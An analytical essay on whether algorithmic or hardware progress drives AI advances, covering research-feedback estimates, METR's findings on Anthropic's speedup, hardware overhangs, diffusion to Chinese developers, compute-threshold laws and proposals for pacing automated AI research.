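1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
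2. The increase in research productivity from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index.
3. The number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, which they estimate at 6.5.

The product, which is the software loop's strength, exceeds 1 if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. The estimate of the actual increase compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the older model. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the loop's strength roughly 0.6.

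By this estimate, software alone couldn't sustain an acceleration, but software and hardware together might if the loops through chips and data had a strength of more than 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated the strength of those loops.

The 9% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. But they also expect each further point to be worth more than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The assumption about research inputs may be out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithms aren't improving that fast, the return to research is below 1 and the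 threshold is higher.

### Arguments about the compute bottleneck

People who think software could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips accept that ideas need testing, but argue that better researchers need fewer tests. A careful researcher can throw out a bad idea before running anything, design one experiment that answers three questions, or stop a training run as soon as it goes wrong. AI is already making some of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

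Researchers can also use smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their formula but treat it as fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the factor would rise and the bottleneck would ease without new hardware.

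The most serious problem with relying on small experiments is that they can undervalue algorithms whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer. A good theory of how algorithms scale could correct for that, but testing the theory would require some large experiments.

Better algorithms might also relieve the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes a tenth of the compute it used to, a company can run ten times as many tests on models of that ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the company's best models benefit in the same proportion. If researchers want to test ideas on models as capable as the current best, they can't run more tests than before, because the best models have improved too. They can run more only if less capable models, which take less compute to train, are good enough.

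Some improvements, such as tuning programs to particular chips, also have natural limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe how limits on part of a system could produce a spurt of progress and then a slowdown. Suppose a system has two necessary parts that each take half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute that part needs to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. The spurt can continue only if AI also learns to improve the other part. This may be possible, since some algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude without reaching a limit.

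AI is likely to be best at research where it can check its own results with little compute, such as making a program run faster. Judging a new model design is harder because it may require a large training run. So on existing chips, AI might improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at work that is harder to check, which is also part of AGI as the term is normally used.

Data may be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of old text is probably a one-time gain, but AI can help create new exercises for later stages of training. Creating them uses inference compute, so it would compete with all other uses of the same chips.

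### The evidence from Anthropic

The best recent evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled by October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29 and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length.

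The speedup is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's previous estimate, which left out some unreleased models, was 1.7.

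METR attributes most of the current acceleration, roughly 80% according to Infobae, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. At that share, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Other causes played a large part in late 2025. That fits Todd's earlier view, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was making researchers more productive but probably not by enough to explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview.

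Employees reported far larger effects than METR found for the company as a whole. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cunningham and colleagues also cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer adds per day. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. A shortage of compute for experiments would produce this gap, because researchers would finish their programs sooner and then wait for chips. Exaggerated answers or extra code of little value would also produce it. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

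Suppose that compute and algorithms each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and that compute's contribution stayed the same. If the total pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI raised the contribution from algorithms 2.6-fold. In a production function with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most have doubled that contribution, assuming that progress is proportional to research output. METR's central estimate therefore counts somewhat against that elasticity. But if the total pace rose only 1.3-fold, the same calculation gives an increase of about 1.5-fold, well below the limit, so METR's range is too wide to rule out a severe bottleneck.

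The report also doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but compute was still growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in training compute, experimental compute, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was assessing a company that expects to keep buying chips. METR also wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

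Progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make its estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low for future years if AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help most in estimating how well labour can replace compute. In a statement published by AP, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

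### How forecasters read the evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development greatly. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Like METR's report, that estimate shows what AI can add to research while the stock of chips is still growing.

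thezvi also expects rapid progress and was surprised that other people found METR's results surprising. According to the same article, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. An underestimate of that size suggests that a shortage of compute has so far held AI-assisted research back less than some informed people expected.

Erdil, a co-author of the 2024 survey and formerly of Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An earlier interview that Erdil and Besiroglu gave to Patel opens with the view that AGI will take another three decades.

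A low elasticity of substitution would be a good reason for a forecast like Erdil's, but not the only one. Someone who thinks AI researchers could manage with very few experiments might still expect full automation to take until 2040, because AI has to learn work that is hard to check or that depends on data nobody has collected. Someone else who thinks compute is a severe bottleneck might expect AGI by 2030 because companies are buying so many chips. A halt in chip production should change the 2030 forecast much more than the 2040 one.

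## What practical difference does it make which of the two advances?

If a company could build the same AI system either with a tenfold better algorithm or with ten times as many chips, its choice could affect how suddenly AGI arrives, how soon everyone else benefits, and which laws apply. The claim that software is virtual circuitry may therefore be wrong in its strongest form, which holds that it makes no practical difference whether software or hardware improves.

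### How suddenly AGI would arrive

Many early forecasts of AGI relied on hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a version in which cheap computers exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades. Researchers then write the software within another two decades, so human-level AI arrives before 2060. Critics such as Lanier usually attack the second step, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right and software was the last obstacle.

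*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains that the last obstacle to AGI affects how quickly progress can continue after the first AGI is built. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build the first AGI as soon as the largest computer they can afford is able to run it. They will have no computing power left for a second copy, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, chips will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they will have more computing power than one AGI needs (a hardware overhang), so they can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

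Suppose that in 2030 a computer able to run one AGI costs $1 billion, but nobody has the software until 2040. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, $1 billion of hardware will run 16 copies in 2040. If it doubles every year and a half, the rate Lanier took for Moore's Law, the same money will buy enough hardware to run about 100.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early AGI followed by fairly gradual growth, while pessimists should expect a late AGI followed by a sharp jump. A late but smooth transition seemed hard to argue for coherently. The sharp jump would be more dangerous, because people would have little time to make the AI safe and the first developer would have a large advantage.

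Sandberg leaned toward the pessimistic view. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. This was likely because progress depended on rare ideas and on experiments that had to be done one after another. A field with 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

Extra hardware can make an AI faster without making it more intelligent. An AI that runs 1,000 times faster might still reach the same wrong answer, only sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, either of which could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, an AI designs faster chips, runs on them, and so designs the next chips in less time. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months,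 and the total stays under four years however many doublings follow. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a more intelligent successor, which is then better at designing the next one.

A hardware overhang would give AGI a single large increase in speed or numbers. A speed explosion would need a series of new chips, so factories would limit its pace. An intelligence explosion might need only better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such progress could be especially fast because manufacturing wouldn't slow it. The paper also predicts that, soon after AI can automate AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

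All those copies might achieve less than their number suggests. A carmaker that doubles its workers and factories can make at least twice as many cars. But two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second discovery adds almost nothing, because any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it. Trammell (2026) therefore argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to research may not double the pace of progress. The copies would still be valuable for work that keeps its value when repeated, such as answering customers' questions.

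### Is there any spare hardware?

A common objection to the overhang argument is that chips don't sit idle until AGI arrives, because their owners find other uses for them. In 2010 people could reasonably treat hardware growth as independent of AI, since most computers were bought for other reasons. Something like an overhang did build up from those purchases. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, companies were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games. Chip factories could easily switch to new designs, and huge amounts of digital text were available for training.

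By its figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That is nearly fivefold a year, faster than the 3.3-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so the total may be too high. On either figure, the industry took years to use up this overhang, which consisted mainly of factories that could make AI chips rather than finished chips that could start running a new program right away.

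Today, most advanced chips go to companies that already want them for AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold. Martin's *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026) reports that Nvidia's comments on its results in late August suggested supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year. On November 17, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still reported more demand than supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

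Later that month, the market had "a sudden overhang of supply", according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. In NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an AI company executive says that long-term rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. The article also reports that 59% of participants at an event for trading chip contracts were sellers and 23% were buyers.

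This overhang differs in kind from the one Shulman and Sandberg described, and it may not last. Part of it came from a new US export rule, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives the rent for Nvidia's B300 as $7.19 an hour in late November, down 7% from a month earlier but up 58% from a year earlier. The problem may have been that the wrong companies held the chips. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies were reselling capacity they regretted renting, but that rental price indices had stayed fairly stable.

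A shortage doesn't rule out an overhang, however, because chips already in use can be switched to other work. Epoch AI estimates that if the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second. The lower figure is for tasks in which the model processes a lot of text. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run 14 million to 570 million copies at once.

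Nobody knows how much computation an AGI would need. If it took 1,000 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, the lower estimate would still allow 14,000 copies on chips that made up about 40% of the total supply. The owners would have to take those chips away from paying customers, but they would have good reason to if AGI was worth more. So heavy demand makes an overhang expensive to use, but doesn't remove it.

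Gradual improvement in AI would do more to prevent a sudden jump. If each model is only a little better than the last, then when AGI arrives, the world's chips will already be running something almost as capable, and switching to the new model will change little. A sudden jump requires a long period in which chips improve and AI doesn't. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, considers such a plateau and warns that cheap computing power could build up while politicians lose interest in the risks.

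It is harder to imagine hardware advancing while AI software stalls now than it was in 2010. In Nvidia's latest quarter, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%. If AI stopped improving for ten years, customers would probably buy far fewer AI chips, and investment in better ones would fall. But the chips they already owned would become very cheap to rent, so plenty of hardware could still be available if a breakthrough followed a short plateau.

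### How fast each one can move

A company can send new software to its data centres within days, but increasing the world's supply of chips takes much longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

Even with the factories in place, buyers have to wait. The investor newsletter LongYield (2026) reported in May that customers waited 36 to 52 weeks for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* describes shortages of the electrical equipment that data centres need. Neither is as reliable as a manufacturer's own figures, but they give a rough idea of the delays:

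| What the buyer needs | Reported situation |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | 36–52 weeks for delivery |
| Fast memory for AI chips | customers book 12–15 months ahead |
| Advanced chip packaging at TSMC | no free capacity until at least mid-2027 |
| Transformers, switchgear and gas turbines | up to 2–5 years for some equipment |

Some of these waits may have shortened since May, because sellers with unsold servers were offering faster delivery by late November. But other suppliers were still booked well ahead. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, the memory maker Micron had already sold more than 75% of its output for the 2027 financial year. Coherent, which makes optical components, had filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, and some of its customers were reserving parts for 2028.

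Speculative decoding shows how much faster a software gain can spread. A small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in a single pass, so it reads its weights from memory once instead of once per token. It keeps the guesses that come before the first mismatch with its own predictions and discards the rest. If the draft model guesses four tokens and the first three are right, the main model avoids several slow reads of its weights.

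Epoch AI estimates that this raises the chips' total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it speeds up writing an answer but not reading the question. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, the chip industry takes about five to seven months to add that much. A company could get the same increase by installing a new program, but only once, and Epoch AI thinks most large providers already have.

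Many software improvements can't be used right away. A better way of training models has no effect on customers until someone has trained a model with it, which can take months. Discovering the method may take years, and more money doesn't reliably speed that up. A fair comparison with hardware has to include this time, just as it includes the time to design a chip and build the factory. The two still differ in the last step, when a finished improvement reaches everyone who could use it. This step costs almost nothing for software, but for hardware it means making millions of chips.

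The difference is also smaller for a single company than for the world, because a company that wants more chips can rent them from another. For example, xAI couldn't make full use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it over to Anthropic in 2026, according to Second Thoughts. NOWnews reports that Anthropic and Google can cancel their computing contracts with SpaceX, which owns xAI, with 90 days' notice after an initial period. A single developer's compute can therefore rise or fall sharply within months, even though the world's total can't.

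Because hardware advances slowly, forecasters can estimate next year's supply of chips from orders and construction sites, but they have no similar way to predict next year's ideas. The chip estimate may still be wrong. Fakti.bg quotes a warning from OpenAI's Sam Altman that several chip makers may be planning around the same few customers and counting the same orders more than once.

### Who else gets the benefit

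An algorithm can run in thousands of places at once. A competitor can read about it in a paper, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. Trained weights are also easy to copy, and a company can't take them back once it has published them. Chips are different because the time one customer uses on them is unavailable to others.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more performance for the same money. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the leaders, can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). The difference may therefore not be as simple as software progress helping everyone catch up and hardware progress helping only those who can pay.

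Suppose a leading company can afford 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one 10^25, and both get an algorithm that is ten times as efficient. The smaller company can now match what the leader could do before the improvement. But the leader can now do what would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP, so it still has ten times as much effective compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the companies with the most compute will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that these abilities will later become widely available. That delay is an opportunity to prepare defences.

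This argument partly supports the claim that the source of progress doesn't matter, because cheaper chips have the same two effects. If a dollar buys ten times as much computation, the smaller company can again match the leader's old results, and the leader again moves ahead. The source does matter for keeping companies out, because a government can stop a company from buying a chip more easily than it can stop the company from learning an idea.

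China is the best current example. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, so this lag is also a rough measure of how far open models are behind the leading closed ones.

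At the plausible growth rates used earlier, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. A country with equally good algorithms but a sixteenth of the compute would then be about 13 months behind, or about ten and a half months if efficiency grows sixfold. The actual gap is smaller, so Chinese companies seem to be making up for some of their lack of chips. The calculation is crude, because a country's total compute isn't the compute behind its best model, and American companies use a lot of theirs to serve customers.

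ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the catching up to "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy similar training tasks at a lower price. They can also learn from blog posts, gossip or spying. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

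If that is right, a slowdown in the US would slow China too. If American companies held back every new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' compute or research methods to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

Customers already use the cheaper models. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that the American share of its traffic fell from around 70% to around 30% in a year. Customers of one routing service may not be typical, and American companies still earn far more. The combined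 income of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

If an algorithm's gain grows with scale, a company that copies it benefits less than a rival with more compute. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grew as the fifth root of the budget, so a developer with 16 times the budget would get about 1.7 times as large a gain from the same algorithm. Companies can also keep their methods secret for a while. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which could not stay true for long if every improvement leaked immediately.

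Hardware can also be less exclusive than it looks, because a company can rent chips in another country without importing them. According to The Business Times, the US government announced in November that shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia would need its permission. It also planned worldwide restrictions on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to chips they aren't allowed to buy. Controls on chips are easier to enforce than controls on ideas, but they have to cover chips in other countries too.

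### Laws that count operations

Several laws apply to AI models based on how many operations were used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26, and its duties begin in January 2027.

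These laws measure physical compute, so a better algorithm can move a model from one side of the line to the other. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a level of capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* in *t* years:

| Years from now | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
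| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The compute needed falls tenfold in about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. The rate of catch-up progress may be more relevant, because the question is how little compute someone needs to repeat an existing capability. At the median estimate of 16-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes ten months.

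By compute alone, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall outside California's definition, because they took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic may still have duties under the law if even one of its models exceeds that threshold. Training compute also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses when it runs, and that matters more now that models can reason for a long time before answering.

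Hardware progress can make a fixed compute threshold too broad, while software progress can make it too narrow. If a company's largest training run grows fourfold a year, it will go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. More companies will then exceed the threshold with models that are ordinary by the standards of the time, while a more efficient developer stays below it with a more capable model.

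Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep it at the same level of capability, but this would not work for long. At the faster rate in the table, the threshold would fall to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP after five years, which one good AI chip can perform in about five months. The law would then apply to anyone who could afford a single chip, and governments could not realistically check all of those people.

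In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. An outsider can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. A high threshold also spares almost all small developers from paperwork. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, then base the developer's obligations on the results.

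Used this way, a threshold can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, as long as someone keeps it up to date. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate models that fall below it. California has to review its definitions every year from 2027. But Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work well.

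Export controls also measure hardware, but algorithmic progress affects them differently. The US rules of 2023 rated a chip mainly by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each number. They are meant to keep China behind, not to stop it from ever reaching a certain capability. If everyone's algorithms become six times as efficient, a country with a sixteenth of the compute still has a sixteenth of the effective compute. The controls become less effective only if the country with fewer chips finds better algorithms or copies results with less compute than the leader used to produce them. If they were meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach permanently, they would fail for the same reason as a fixed training threshold.

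### Pacing AI by what it can do

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. If software can improve quickly on existing chips, a limit on the size of training runs would leave much of the progress the employees were worried about unrestricted.

Some proposals therefore depend on what AI can do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments first decide how much automation of AI research would pose a severe risk. If automation passed that level, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to making existing AI more widely useful. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing research this way would outweigh the drawbacks, so they mainly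 recommend preparations, such as giving the government more information about automated research.

Anthropic has proposed measuring how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. It estimates that Claude has led 26% of this work since August and played some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company also measures how well it monitors its AI agents and how much of its research compute goes to safety, which was 6% in one week of July. A regulator could follow such figures even if training runs stopped growing, but they depend on a company's judgement about its own work, and agreeing on whether a person or an AI led a project is much harder than counting chips.

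The same difficulty affects rules that would block dangerous models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks governments should have the power to block them but expects disputes over their decisions, because the science of assessing risk is still immature. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. Lifland prefers to limit how much compute companies may use for AI research. This would limit hardware in order to slow software progress, and its effect would depend on how easily automated researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

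Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours making companies wait 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before they use it to improve future models. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a version of this rule that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The group estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

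On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

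Lifland's explanation is that Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay. In six weeks, algorithms would become about 13% more efficient if efficiency triples each year, or 23% if it grows sixfold. The run can use these improvements when it begins, so the model should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The chips reserved for the run can also do other work in the meantime. If the delay had come from a shortage of chips that also stopped experiments, the company would have recovered much less of the lost time.

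Both descriptions of the delay could be right, because six weeks can matter a lot to a company's competitive position without much changing when a capability first appears. The extra time may also help Anthropic protect the model's weights, which would be worthwhile even if the delay postponed no capabilities.

The estimate of two to three days comes from a model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The error could be larger if the next pretrained model would speed up research much more than the current one. OpenAI's perplexity series gives some reason to expect this, since its models began to solve open problems in mathematics once their pretraining loss fell far enough. In that case, a six-week delay would also mean six weeks without a much better research assistant.

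Anthropic's other experiment is a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects that keeping to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The rule delays research more than the postponed training run does because it applies to every new model.
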